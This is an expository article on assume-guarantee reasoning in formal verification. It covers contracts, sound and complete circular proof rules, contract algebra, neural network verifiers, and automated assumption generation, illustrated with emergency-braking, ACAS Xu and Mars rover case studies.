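# Assume-Guarantee Verification and the Reuse of Components in Learned Systems

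## What does it mean to verify a component under assumptions?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for proving that a large system behaves correctly by proving things about its parts. An engineer shows that one part, called a component, behaves as required if its surroundings meet a stated condition, does the same for the other parts, and then combines the results into a claim about the whole. The method belongs to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely written specification. A proof covers every input and order of events that the model allows, whereas a test shows only what the system did on the inputs someone tried.

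One common technique, model checking, gets that coverage by search. A program explores every state the model can reach, where a state is a full snapshot of the system's values at one moment. It either finds no violation or returns a sequence of steps that leads to one. The difficulty is the number of states. If two components have state sets Q₁ and Q₂, their joint states are the product Q₁ × Q₂, because each component can be in any of its states whatever state the other is in. Tripakis (2019) gives small examples in the lecture slides *Formal System Modeling*. Ten processes with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Doubling the states per process raises that to just over ten trillion, and doubling the number of processes instead raises it to 10²⁰. At a million states per second, searching ten billion states takes under three hours, and searching 10²⁰ takes about three million years.

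This growth is known as state explosion. Over forty years, better algorithms have made it possible to verify much larger systems, but Tripakis still ranks state explosion as the number one problem in formal verification. Checking the ten processes one at a time would require examining 100 states, plus whatever the assumptions add. This reduction is the main advantage of verifying components separately over monolithic verification, which checks the whole system at once.

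### Triples and contracts

Few components behave well in every setting, so a proof about a component has to specify the settings it covers. The basic statement is a triple ⟨A, M, G⟩, where M is the component, A is an assumption about its surroundings and G is the guarantee. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) define the triple (with P in place of G) as true when, for every environment E, if E and M running together satisfy A, they also satisfy G. For finite models, and for guarantees of the form "nothing bad ever happens", a computer can decide whether a triple is true. It runs M alongside one small machine that permits only the behaviour A allows and another that enters an error state at the first violation of G. The triple is true exactly when no sequence of steps reaches the error state.

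The pair (A, G), without M, is a contract that many different components might fulfil. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) compare a contract to the information in a component's datasheet, and use automatic emergency braking as their example. A supervisor program reads the distance to an obstacle and sends speed commands to the vehicle. Part of the vehicle's assumption is that every command is between 0 and 6 metres per second, and at most 3 when the car is supposed to be slowing down. The vehicle guarantees that its speed is never negative and is within half a metre per second of the command one second later.

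Now suppose the supervisor sends a command of 8, which violates the assumption. The contract then allows the car to do 8, or 0, or 30, because an implementation is valid if it satisfies "A implies G", and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. The car may well respond sensibly to a command of 8, but the contract doesn't guarantee it. By the same rule, if no environment could satisfy the assumption, every component would fulfil the contract, and the proof would be worthless.

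Plain implication also doesn't account for the order in which A and G fail. Suppose the car overshoots its command by 3 metres per second at second 5, and the supervisor sends its first illegal command at second 60. A is false of the run as a whole, so the implication is true, even though the car broke its guarantee while the supervisor's commands were still legal. Abadi and Lamport had used plain implication in earlier work, but *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) replaces it with a stronger condition, that G must stay true at least one step longer than A does.

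### Where the idea came from

As Stark (1986) points out in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, the preconditions and postconditions that Floyd and Hoare introduced for sequential programs in the late 1960s already pair an assumption with a guarantee. The precondition is what a program relies on when it starts, and the postcondition is what it delivers if it finishes. Concurrent programs need more, because their environment can interfere while they run. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified processes that communicate only by messages, using a pair of assertions for each process. In Stark's account, the second assertion must hold before any message has passed, and after each further message as long as the first held up to that point. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, addressed programs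 that share variables, using a "rely-condition" to state the interference a programmer may expect and a "guarantee-condition" to limit the interference the program may cause. Jones objected that the existing method, by Owicki and Gries, proved the finished components correct in isolation and only then checked that the proofs did not interfere, so a wrong assumption could surface after people had built on it. Jones acknowledged that the alternative worked for a narrow class of problems and did not yet handle deadlock.

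Bertrand Meyer popularised "design by contract" for software before engineers of physical systems adopted contracts. In the 2000s, several groups developed contract theories for systems that mix software, hardware and physical parts. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) proposed a generic mathematical model as part of SPEEDS, a European research project. Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe how contracts then went from a way of specifying software to a central philosophy of systems engineering. Much of the motive was commercial. A car maker assembles subsystems from suppliers who use different methods and tools. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces many costly rounds of redesign to incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as missing failure rates or unmentioned interference through shared resources. Writing the assumptions down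 also settles which company is responsible for what.

### What a neural network verifier proves

For the purposes of proof, a neural network is a function, built from layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. Training sets the weights and constants. Much verification work uses the rectified linear unit as the nonlinear function, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

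*Learning to Split* (2025) has a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose an output of −0.5 or less is dangerous. At the input (0.3, 0.7) the first unit gives 0.6 and the second gives 0, so y is −0.6 and the network is unsafe there. But if x₁ is at most 0.2, the first unit gives at most 0.4. The second is never negative, so y is at least −0.4. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. The result is a contract with x₁ ≤ 0.2 as the assumption and y > −0.5 as the guarantee. The contract implies nothing about inputs with x₁ above 0.2, which include both dangerous ones such as (0.3, 0.7) and harmless ones such as (0.3, 0), where y is −0.3.

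A network verifier automates this kind of argument. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a verifier as taking a network, a condition on inputs and a condition on outputs, and deciding whether every input that meets the input condition gives an output that meets the output condition. If not, the verifier returns a counterexample. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) writes the problem as a triple ⟨f, P, Q⟩. This looks like ⟨A, M, G⟩ with the first two entries swapped, but Q describes the *undesired* outputs, so the desired answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no input in P leads to an output in Q.

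Doing this by hand quickly becomes impossible. Each ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. The networks in one version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, are this size. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) analyses them region by region. One of its results is that the network advises "clear of conflict" for every input whose five rescaled values differ from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) by at most 0.28 in total.

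Both conditions in such a result are statements about numbers. Nobody knows how to write "the camera image shows a red light" as a formula over pixels, and a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power 1.8 million different values, too many to list. Verifiers therefore usually work with a stand-in, such as all the images very close to one known picture of a red light.

### Four kinds of assumption

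A proof can rest on assumptions about input values, the behaviour of other components, the environment or data, and the hardware and tools. The ways to check these assumptions differ considerably.

The simplest assumptions are about input values. For example, Jones's specification of a program that finds the smallest member of a set requires the set to be non-empty. The car's command range and the ACAS Xu region are also assumptions of this kind. If the values come from another component with a proved guarantee, we can use logic to check whether that guarantee implies the assumption. If they come from outside the system, a program can at least test each value as it arrives.

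Other components can also cause problems through their behaviour over time. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) describes a register through which an environment passes values to a system. If a read can happen halfway through a write, the system may pick up an arbitrary value, even one of the wrong type, unless both sides follow a protocol. No precondition can express that protocol. We can still use logic to check the assumption, given a model of the neighbouring component. In the braking example, the car's contract also requires that the supervisor command motion infinitely often, and the supervisor's guarantee includes this. Showing that the surroundings meet an assumption is called discharging it, and proof rules determine when discharged assumptions justify a claim about the whole system.

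Assumptions about the environment are harder to check, because nobody has a proof of how traffic behaves. The supervisor's contract assumes that the road becomes clear infinitely often. Narter and colleagues inherited a weaker assumption, that urgent conditions and warning conditions would each stop from time to time. They had to strengthen it because the two could alternate forever and the car would never move. Analysis can expose a gap like that, but only observation can show how real traffic behaves, and no finite record can refute a claim that something will eventually happen. For a learned component, the corresponding assumption is usually about the distribution of data, for instance that the images it receives in service resemble those in its training set. Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend run-time guards that reject any input outside the region covered by a proof and trigger a fail-safe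 action. Such a guard can check a single input, but testing an assumption about the distribution requires statistics on many inputs.

Finally, every proof depends on assumptions about hardware and tools. The clearest public list of these is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on the ARM version and some 1,200 lines of start-up code, as well as hardware that works as its formal model predicts. Further verification can remove some assumptions. On some processors, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need validation by other means. One assumption is known to be false, because the hardware model does not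 capture every channel through which information can leak. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but its conclusion covers only the channels in the model.

Many neural network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run on computers that round. The difference matters when a property only just holds or only just fails. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions of this annual competition accepted counterexamples even if they violated a specification's constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, each counterexample is recomputed with fixed software versions, and one that works only within an output tolerance of 0.0001 can no longer overturn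 another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise because the reference computation also rounds.

### Sealed results

Verification is expensive, so engineers would like to prove something about a component once, store the result, and use it later without reopening the component. "Sealed result" is a shorthand for such a stored result and not a standard term in the literature. To be usable by someone who was not there when the proof was done, it must contain:

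- The exact version of the component. For a neural network that means the weights themselves, and for software it means the source code together with its build options. An older post on the seL4 forum, *Which code is verified?*, gives an idea of the precision needed: the proof covered the C code for one hardware platform, with one processor and all other configuration options unset. seL4 still warns that not all proved properties are available on all platforms and configurations.
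- The assumptions, of all four kinds. Those on hardware and tools are easy to leave out, because they seldom appear in the formula that the verifier checked.
- The guarantee, stated over the component's interface, so that a user can apply it without knowing what is inside.
- The evidence: the proof or the verifier's output, with the tool's name, version and settings, and the arithmetic it used. If part of the support is testing, the record has to make that plain, since tests do not cover every case.

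For the ACAS Xu region above, the assumption is the distance of 0.28, the guarantee is the "clear of conflict" advice, and the evidence is a run of the solver Reluplex. A sealed version would also identify which network it applies to, because the system uses 45 networks. Someone who wants to reuse the result in another aircraft has to show that the assumptions hold there, without having to run the solver again.

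## When does proving the parts prove the whole?

Anyone who reuses a sealed result has to discharge its assumptions first. In the simplest case, a second component does this. Suppose an engineer has proved two things about the components M₁ and M₂:

1. M₁ has the property P in any surroundings that satisfy A. As a triple, this is ⟨A, M₁, P⟩.
2. M₂ satisfies A whatever its surroundings do, or ⟨true, M₂, A⟩.

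The basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning lets us conclude that M₁ and M₂ running together have the property P. Any run of the combined system is a sequence of steps that the two components can carry out together. M₂ takes part in the run, so by the second premise the run satisfies A. M₁ also takes part, and A holds, so by the first premise the run has P. Since this is true of every run, the whole system has P.

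The argument relies on a combined system doing only what each of its components allows. Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) and their longer *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) define composition so that this is true. They also exclude combinations that get stuck, such as a pair in which one component always makes x equal to 1 at the next step and the other requires it to be 0. A system with no infinite runs would trivially have every property, including contradictory ones.

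This rule is non-circular, because the proof about M₂ does not rely on M₁. It extends to a chain of any length, in which each component's guarantee serves as the next one's assumption. The rule is sound, as the argument above shows. It is also complete, meaning that if the combined system has the property P, some assumption A makes both premises true. A full description of how M₂ behaves always works as A, but checking M₁ against it amounts to monolithic verification. The rule saves work only when someone finds a much simpler A, which is often the hard part.

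### A worked example

The tool AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment) applies this kind of reasoning to models of a system's architecture. *AGREE Users Guide* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates it on a toy system with three components, named A, B and C. These letters do not stand for assumptions here.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
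| Component B | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| Component C | nothing | output = sum of its two inputs |
| Whole system | input < 10 | output < 50 |

All values are whole numbers. The system's input goes to component A. A's output goes to both B and C, B's output goes to C, and C's output is the output of the system. Cofer, Backes and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models*, list four things to prove, in this order:

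1. The system's input is at most 9. That is below 20, so A's assumption holds.
2. A's output is below 2 × 9 = 18, so it is at most 17. That is also below 20, so B's assumption holds.
3. C assumes nothing, so there is nothing to discharge.
4. B's output is below 17 + 15 = 32, so it is at most 31. C's output is therefore at most 17 + 31 = 48, which is below 50.

Each step uses only the system's assumption and the guarantees of components earlier in the chain. The signals must also be whole numbers, because if they can be fractions, the same contracts allow an output of 50 from an input of 9.5.

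These four steps show that the contracts fit together, but not that component A keeps its output below twice its input. That needs a separate proof, either from a verifier that examines A's code or, if A is made of smaller parts, from the same method applied one level down. *Creating Better System Models* (Kahn, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which still uses a variant of this example, distinguishes between checking interfaces and checking implementations. An interface check tests whether the guarantees upstream satisfy a component's assumptions, as in the first three steps. An implementation check tests whether the parts inside a component deliver what the component guarantees, as the fourth step does for the whole system. The fourth step can fail even when every part is correct. For example, if the system had to keep its output below 48, these three contracts would not be enough.

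### When each part relies on the other

Many systems contain feedback. For example, a controller reacts to a vehicle's speed, which depends on the controller's commands. The natural proof about each component then assumes the other's guarantee, which suggests a circular rule: if component M₁ satisfies property P₁ whenever P₂ holds, and component M₂ satisfies property P₂ whenever P₁ holds, then together they satisfy both.

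That rule is unsound. Maier gives a short counterexample in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003). Suppose both components can do anything, and P₁ and P₂ are the same property, for instance that an alarm never sounds. Both premises are true, because "if the alarm never sounds, then the alarm never sounds" is true of any component. But the conclusion that the two components together will never sound the alarm is false, because nothing prevents them from sounding it.

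Circular definitions can have a unique solution if one of them uses a value from an earlier step. The AGREE guide treats the pair of equations X = 2a/Y and Y = X + d as an error, because X and Y depend on each other in the same instant, and the pair may have no solution or infinitely many. But the pair X = 2a + Y and Y = (previous value of X) + d is fine. Given a starting value, it has exactly one solution, because each new value depends only on values already fixed.

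The same idea repairs the circular rule for safety properties, which are those of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Let g₁ and g₂ be conditions on a single moment. Namjoshi and Trefler write g₂ ▷ g₁, read "g₂ constrains g₁", when g₁ holds at every step for which g₂ has held at all *earlier* steps. The repaired rule is:

- M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁.
- M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together always satisfy both g₁ and g₂.

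The proof is by induction over time steps. At step 0 there are no earlier steps to rely on, so both conditions must hold without assumptions. If both have held up to step n, the premises imply that both hold at step n + 1, so they hold at every step. Maier's counterexample no longer works, because an unconstrained component can sound the alarm at step 0 and so fails its premise. Abadi and Lamport's requirement that a guarantee outlast its assumption by at least one step has the same purpose.

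Suppose M₁ controls x and M₂ controls y. Both values start at 0, and at every step each component copies the other's previous value. M₁ keeps x at 0 as long as y has been 0 so far, and M₂ does the same for y. The rule lets us conclude, correctly, that both stay at 0.

The claim that x and y each *eventually* become 1 is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something good to happen at some point. If y ever becomes 1, x becomes 1 a step later, and the reverse is also true. So each component achieves its goal if the other does, yet both values stay at 0 forever. When a safety property fails, it fails at some first moment, and the inductive argument shows that there cannot be one. This argument doesn't work for liveness, because at every step the event could still happen later, so a failure has no first moment to rule out.

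A rule can avoid this error by restricting the assumptions it allows, but it then fails to prove some true claims. Namjoshi and Trefler give an example in which one program repeatedly copies y into x, and another makes y true infinitely often. Together they make x true infinitely often, but the circular rule in Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* cannot prove this. The rule only allows assumptions that follow from the safety part of the components' guarantees, and "infinitely often" has no safety part because any finite run can be extended to one that satisfies it. The first program would therefore have to make x true infinitely often without any assumption about y, which it can't do if y is always false.

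Liveness causes no such trouble when the reasoning isn't circular, as in the emergency-braking example, where the supervisor's guarantee depends on assumptions about traffic, not about the vehicle. But Chaki and Gurfinkel, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Omega-Regular Systems and Specifications* (2010), discovered that even the non-circular rule is incomplete if assumptions can describe only infinite sequences. Suppose one component performs *a* and *b* forever in any order. The other performs *a* a finite number of times and then only *c*, and the two can perform *a* only jointly. Together they eventually stop performing *a*, so the first component ends up doing only *b*. The obvious assumption for proving this is that *a* happens finitely often. It should mention only *a*, since the first component has nothing to do with *c*. But the only infinite sequence containing just *a*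 is *a* repeated forever, so the right assumption cannot be written down. The rule becomes complete again if assumptions can also describe finite sequences.

Chaki and Gurfinkel also prove that a different circular rule is sound and complete for infinite behaviour. It uses one assumption for each component. Each component must satisfy the required property under its own assumption, and any behaviour that violates both assumptions must also satisfy the property. Every behaviour falls under one of these cases, so the rule doesn't need induction over time. Other circular rules, such as the one in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026), apply to components that behave randomly.

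### Why some correct circular arguments are always missed

Sound circular rules usually have a side condition that limits when they apply. Maier calls a rule complete if its side condition is true whenever the premises and conclusion are all true, so that the rule never excludes a correct inference. A rule is compositional if one can check its side condition by asking a fixed list of questions about each component separately, where each question has finitely many possible answers. Maier proved that, for any sufficiently rich class of systems, no circular rule can be sound, complete and compositional. Sequences built from two different actions are rich enough.

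An example adapted from the paper shows why. For each number i, let Sᵢ be a component that repeats *a*, except that after exactly i repetitions it may switch to *b* and stay with *b*. Suppose two of these run together and must agree on every action, and the requirement is that *b* never happens. If their numbers differ, they can never agree on when to switch, so *b* never happens, but if their numbers are equal, it can. The circular premises are vacuously true in both cases, as in the alarm example, so the side condition must be true exactly when the numbers differ.

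Suppose the side condition involves r yes-or-no questions about the first component. There are only 2ʳ possible sets of answers, so among more than 2ʳ components, two must have identical answers. Say these are S₃ and S₅. S₃ paired with S₅ is safe and S₅ paired with S₅ is not, but the side condition has the same value for both pairs. If that value is "true", the rule is unsound, and if it is "false", the rule is incomplete.

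Maier shows that the ▷ rule above is among those that miss correct inferences. Namjoshi and Trefler had already found a simple case where a more general version of it fails. Two programs pass four true-or-false values between them. M₁ has the variables l₁ and r₁, for left and right, and M₂ has l₂ and r₂. At each step l₁ takes the value of r₂, r₁ takes that of l₁, l₂ takes that of r₁, and r₂ takes that of l₂. All four start out true, so they stay true. But suppose we want to prove only that l₁ and l₂ are always true. We would have to show that M₁ keeps l₁ true, assuming only that l₂ has been true so far. The proof fails because the next value of l₁ comes from r₂, and we have assumed nothing about r₂.

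Namjoshi and Trefler's solution is to add two auxiliary conditions, h₁ and h₂, which the person doing the proof can choose freely:

- M₁ satisfies (h₂ and g₂) ▷ ((h₂ implies g₁) and h₁).
- M₂ satisfies (h₁ and g₁) ▷ ((h₁ implies g₂) and h₂).
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together always satisfy both g₁ and g₂.

The induction now has two stages at each step. If all four conditions have held so far, the premises first give h₁ and h₂ at the present step, and these then give g₁ and g₂. For the jugglers, taking h₁ to be "r₁ is true" and h₂ to be "r₂ is true" is enough. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that this rule is sound and also complete, meaning that suitable auxiliary conditions exist whenever the conclusion is true. These conditions need to mention only the variables that the two components share, provided that any assumption about the outside world also mentions only those variables.

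This rule is compositional and circular, but it doesn't contradict Maier's theorem because the two results use different meanings of "complete". For Maier, a rule is complete if, given a fixed set of facts already proved about the components, it yields the conclusion whenever the conclusion is true. Namjoshi and Trefler call a rule complete if, for every true conclusion, *some* choice of auxiliary conditions makes the premises true. For S₃ and S₅, these conditions can be "the first *b* comes after exactly three *a*'s" and "the first *b* comes after exactly five *a*'s". They supply the two numbers, which no fixed list of questions could reveal for every possible component. Maier discusses the earlier version of their work and concludes that a sound, compositional circular rule can be complete in their sense only if it includes auxiliary conditions of this kind. Someone has to guess these conditions,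 which makes the proof harder to find and offsets part of the work saved by splitting the system.

Circular rules prove nothing beyond what non-circular rules prove. Namjoshi and Trefler show how to translate proofs in both directions between their circular rule and the non-circular one. The circular form has the advantage of matching how designers think about components that pass signals back and forth.

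### Calculating with contracts

The rules above combine proofs about components. One can also combine the contracts themselves to work out what a system will guarantee before anyone has built its parts. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) sets out the algebra for this. Components, assumptions and guarantees are all sets of behaviours, and a component has a property if all its behaviours lie in the corresponding set. Before applying the formulas, one adds to each guarantee G every behaviour that violates its assumption A. This doesn't change which components fulfil the contract, since the contract requires nothing of a component when the assumption fails.

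In the table, ∩ means "both", ∪ means "either", ¬ means "not", and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Operation | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, C₁ ≤ C₂ | A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂ | C₁ assumes no more and guarantees no less, so a component that fulfils C₁ also fulfils C₂. |
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂) | Two connected components deliver both guarantees. Their surroundings must meet both assumptions, except where the components do this for each other. |
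| Conjunction, C₁ ∧ C₂ | (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂) | A single component fulfils two contracts, and has to work wherever either assumption holds. |

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses the same definitions of refinement and composition for systems of AI agents.

The AGREE example shows how composition and refinement work together. If the system's input is x, component A's output is at most 2x − 1, which satisfies B's assumption whenever x is at most 10. B's output is at most 14 more than A's, so their sum, which is the system's output, is at most (2x − 1) + (2x + 13) = 4x + 12. The composite contract assumes x ≤ 10 and guarantees an output of at most 4x + 12. It refines the required contract because it accepts every input below 10 and keeps the output to at most 48 for those inputs. The composite contract mentions only the system's own input and output. The ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) term turns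 B's assumption about an internal wire into a condition on x, because the surroundings don't have to prevent behaviour that the components' guarantees already exclude.

Conjunction combines contracts that different people write for the same component. Suppose one contract requires an output below 50 for inputs below 10, and another requires an output below 30 for inputs below 5. A component that fulfils the conjunction accepts any input below 10 and keeps its output below 50, or below 30 when the input is below 5.

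The algebra also handles Maier's counterexample safely. Suppose two contracts each assume and guarantee that the alarm never sounds. Once the behaviours that violate the assumption are added to each guarantee, both guarantees allow every behaviour. The composite therefore guarantees nothing but still assumes that the alarm never sounds, so the surroundings have to prevent the alarm.

Composition also preserves refinement. If a supplier's contract refines C₁, then its composition with C₂ refines C₁ ∥ C₂. This lets several companies develop parts of one system independently.

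### Pacti and contracts about time

The formulas quickly become unwieldy when applied repeatedly, and the results mention internal signals that a user of the whole system never sees. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that rewrites each result using only external inputs and outputs. In one example, a buffer assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output no greater than i. This output feeds a second buffer, which assumes an input of at most 1 and guarantees an output o′ no greater than its input. Pacti returns a contract that assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. The simplified contract may assume more or guarantee less than the exact composition, but any system that fulfils the exact one also fulfils the simplified one. If two components drive each other's inputs and both make assumptions about those inputs, Pacti reports an error instead of attempting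 a circular argument.

Pacti also computes the quotient, which is the least demanding contract for a missing component that would let a partial design meet its overall contract. Incer and colleagues apply it to a car that must react correctly to whatever is on a crosswalk. Pacti uses the required probability of safe behaviour at each distance and the controller's known contract to calculate how often the object detector must recognise a pedestrian. At distance d, the detector must do so at least 1.02 − 0.063d of the time, and never less than 60%. At d = 1, this is about 96%. A developer can compare these figures with the detector's results on a test set.

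The early version of Pacti did not represent time, so it could not handle a guarantee such as "the car moves infinitely often". Narter and colleagues extended it to contracts in a format called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1). A GR(1) contract can contain conditions on the starting state, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. Removing the internal signals is the difficult part. Suppose an internal signal p is true infinitely often, and the system needs p and an external signal s to be true at the same time infinitely often. It isn't enough for s to be true infinitely often, because s might be true only when p is false. If nothing more is known about p, then s must eventually become true and stay true, and GR(1) cannot express that condition.

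Narter and colleagues therefore accept results that are sound but not always exact. Their procedure examines a limited window of time steps, starting from the present one, so it can miss a fact that an earlier step has fixed. In one of their examples, the exact answer is a reasonable condition on the external signals, but the procedure returns "false". This is safe but useless as an assumption, because no environment can satisfy it. The running time also depends heavily on the number of signals the procedure has to remove. In one family of tests with true-or-false signals, two signals took 0.06 seconds, six took 27 seconds, and eight took more than ten minutes. With numerical signals and linear constraints, all tests with up to eight signals finished in under a second.

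## How are the assumptions found, and does splitting the proof save work?

The basic rule needs a simple assumption that is strict enough for M₁ to have the property P, but loose enough for M₂ to satisfy. For about two decades, engineers found such assumptions by trial and error. They checked a component with no assumption and looked at the counterexample. If the counterexample could not happen in the real system, they added a condition to exclude it and checked again. In the early 2000s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center automated this work.

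### The weakest assumption

For a component M and a property P, the weakest assumption is the condition W such that, for every environment E:

E and M together satisfy P if and only if E satisfies W.

The "if" makes W safe to rely on, and the "only if" means W never excludes an environment that would have worked. Păsăreanu and colleagues define W relative to an interface, which is the set of actions the assumption may mention. With a smaller interface, W can distinguish fewer cases, so it may have to be stricter.

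Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2002), in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, showed how to compute W for finite-state components and safety properties. In their example, a writer acquires a lock, enters a critical section (a stretch of code that updates a shared variable), exits, releases the lock and starts again. The environment can use the same lock, which only one party can hold at a time, but nothing forces it to do so before entering its own critical section. The property is that the two are never in their critical sections at the same time. The computation has three steps:

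1. **Combine the component with an error state.** The program builds the joint states of the writer, the lock and the property, and directs every violation to an error state. It then hides the writer's own actions, which the environment can't control, and merges states that look the same from outside. Besides the error state, four states remain. The environment is either inside or outside its critical section, with or without the lock.
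2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If the environment is inside without the lock, the writer can acquire the lock and enter too, and nothing the environment does can reliably prevent this. That state therefore also counts as an error. If the starting state had become an error in this way, no environment could have made the component safe.
3. **Remove the error state.** The program first makes the machine deterministic, so that each sequence of actions leads to a single state. A sequence that only *might* end in an error counts as an error. Deleting the error state and all transitions into it leaves the assumption.

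The result for this example is:

| Environment's state | Acquire | Release | Enter | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, without the lock | Now has the lock | No restriction | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Outside, with the lock | No restriction | Now without the lock | Now inside | Forbidden |
| Inside, with the lock | No restriction | Forbidden | Forbidden | Now outside |

"No restriction" marks actions that the lock itself blocks, such as releasing a lock one doesn't hold. W doesn't need to forbid these actions because they can never happen. The rest of the table amounts to the rule a programmer would have written, that the environment must hold the lock whenever it is inside.

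Giannakopoulou and colleagues applied the method to the Executive, the plan-running software of an experimental Mars rover called K9. They expected one assumption to require other code to use a lock when accessing a shared variable. The computed assumption was weaker because it also took into account which values the variable could have. The component, together with its locks and the property, had 426 states, and the assumption had 12. Making a machine deterministic takes exponential time in the worst case, but that did not happen here.

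A computed assumption is useful even without a model of the environment, because a monitor can check it at run time. Researchers have since used the same idea to work out what a perception network must get right.

### Learning an assumption instead

The construction above produces nothing if it runs out of memory before it finishes. It may also do more than necessary, since a proof about one particular M₂ often needs only a simpler, stricter assumption. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) therefore approximates W in successive steps, using L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. Here the unknown machine is W, and a model checker answers the questions.

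In the first kind, a membership query, the model checker runs M₁ with a single sequence of interface actions and checks whether P can fail. L* records the answers in a table and groups sequences that have behaved alike under every continuation tried so far. Each group of permitted sequences becomes a state of a candidate assumption A.

The second kind of question is whether the candidate is good enough. The model checker answers it as follows:

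1. It checks whether M₁ satisfies P under A. If not, A permits a harmful sequence, and L* uses the counterexample to build a new candidate.
2. If M₁ passes, it checks whether M₂ satisfies A. If so, both premises of the basic rule are true and the proof is complete.
3. If M₂ fails, there is a sequence that M₂ can perform and A forbids. The model checker runs M₁ with that sequence. If P fails, the system has a real fault. If P holds, A was too strict, and L* uses the sequence to revise it.

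Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a communication channel. One component, Input, takes in an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement before taking another. Another, Output, receives the item, outputs it and acknowledges it. Inputs and outputs must alternate, starting with an input. M₁ is Input, so the assumption describes Output in terms of the actions *send*, *output* and *ack*.

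Membership queries show that *output* is harmful as a first action and that *send* and *ack* are not. The first candidate assumption has one state, which always permits *send* and *ack* and never permits *output*. It fails the first check because an *ack* without an *output* lets Input take two items in a row. The second candidate forbids *ack* immediately after the first *send* and permits *output* instead. It passes both checks, which proves the property.

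Suppose that Output is faulty and sometimes acknowledges an item without outputting it. The second check fails on the sequence *send, ack*. Running Input with this sequence produces two inputs in a row, so the fault is real. Suppose instead that Output can accept several *send* actions before it outputs anything. The check then fails on *send, send, output*, which the candidate also forbids. But Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, so the sequence is harmless and the candidate was too strict. After two more rounds, L* finds an assumption that works, which here is W itself.

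The procedure always ends with a proof or a real counterexample, because each candidate has more states than the one before and none has more than W. If memory runs out first, developers can still use the latest candidate to see roughly what the component needs.

### What the case studies measured

Cobleigh and colleagues tested the method on two components of the K9 Executive. Checking them together explored 3,630 states. With learned assumptions, the largest single check explored 464, about an eighth as many. But the whole procedure took 8.6 seconds instead of 0.5, because it involved many separate checks. It found a real violation with the fourth candidate assumption, which had only five states. Giannakopoulou and colleagues had earlier reported success for a property with practically the same wording, and Cobleigh and colleagues don't explain the difference.

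Păsăreanu and colleagues then made the assumptions smaller by limiting which actions they include. In a small client-server example, cutting the interface actions from eight to four reduced the assumption from eight states to three. Their procedure starts with the interface actions that appear in the property and adds others only when a counterexample turns out to be a false alarm. In a model of the Mars Exploration Rovers' flight software, with three users competing for shared resources and the system split in two, this shrank the largest assumption from 377 states to eight.

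They also compared this improved method with monolithic verification, on a computer with one gigabyte of memory. These are the results for the Mars Exploration Rovers, where the property was that driving and communication never happen at the same time:

| Users | Whole system, time | Split, time | Whole system, memory | Split, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 MB | 1.2 MB |
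| 3 | 0.11 s | 4.8 s | 4.1 MB | 3.5 MB |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 13.7 s | 14.3 MB | 9.6 MB |
| 5 | 27.7 s | 35.2 s | 14.2 MB | 19.0 MB |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 91.8 s | – | 47.1 MB |

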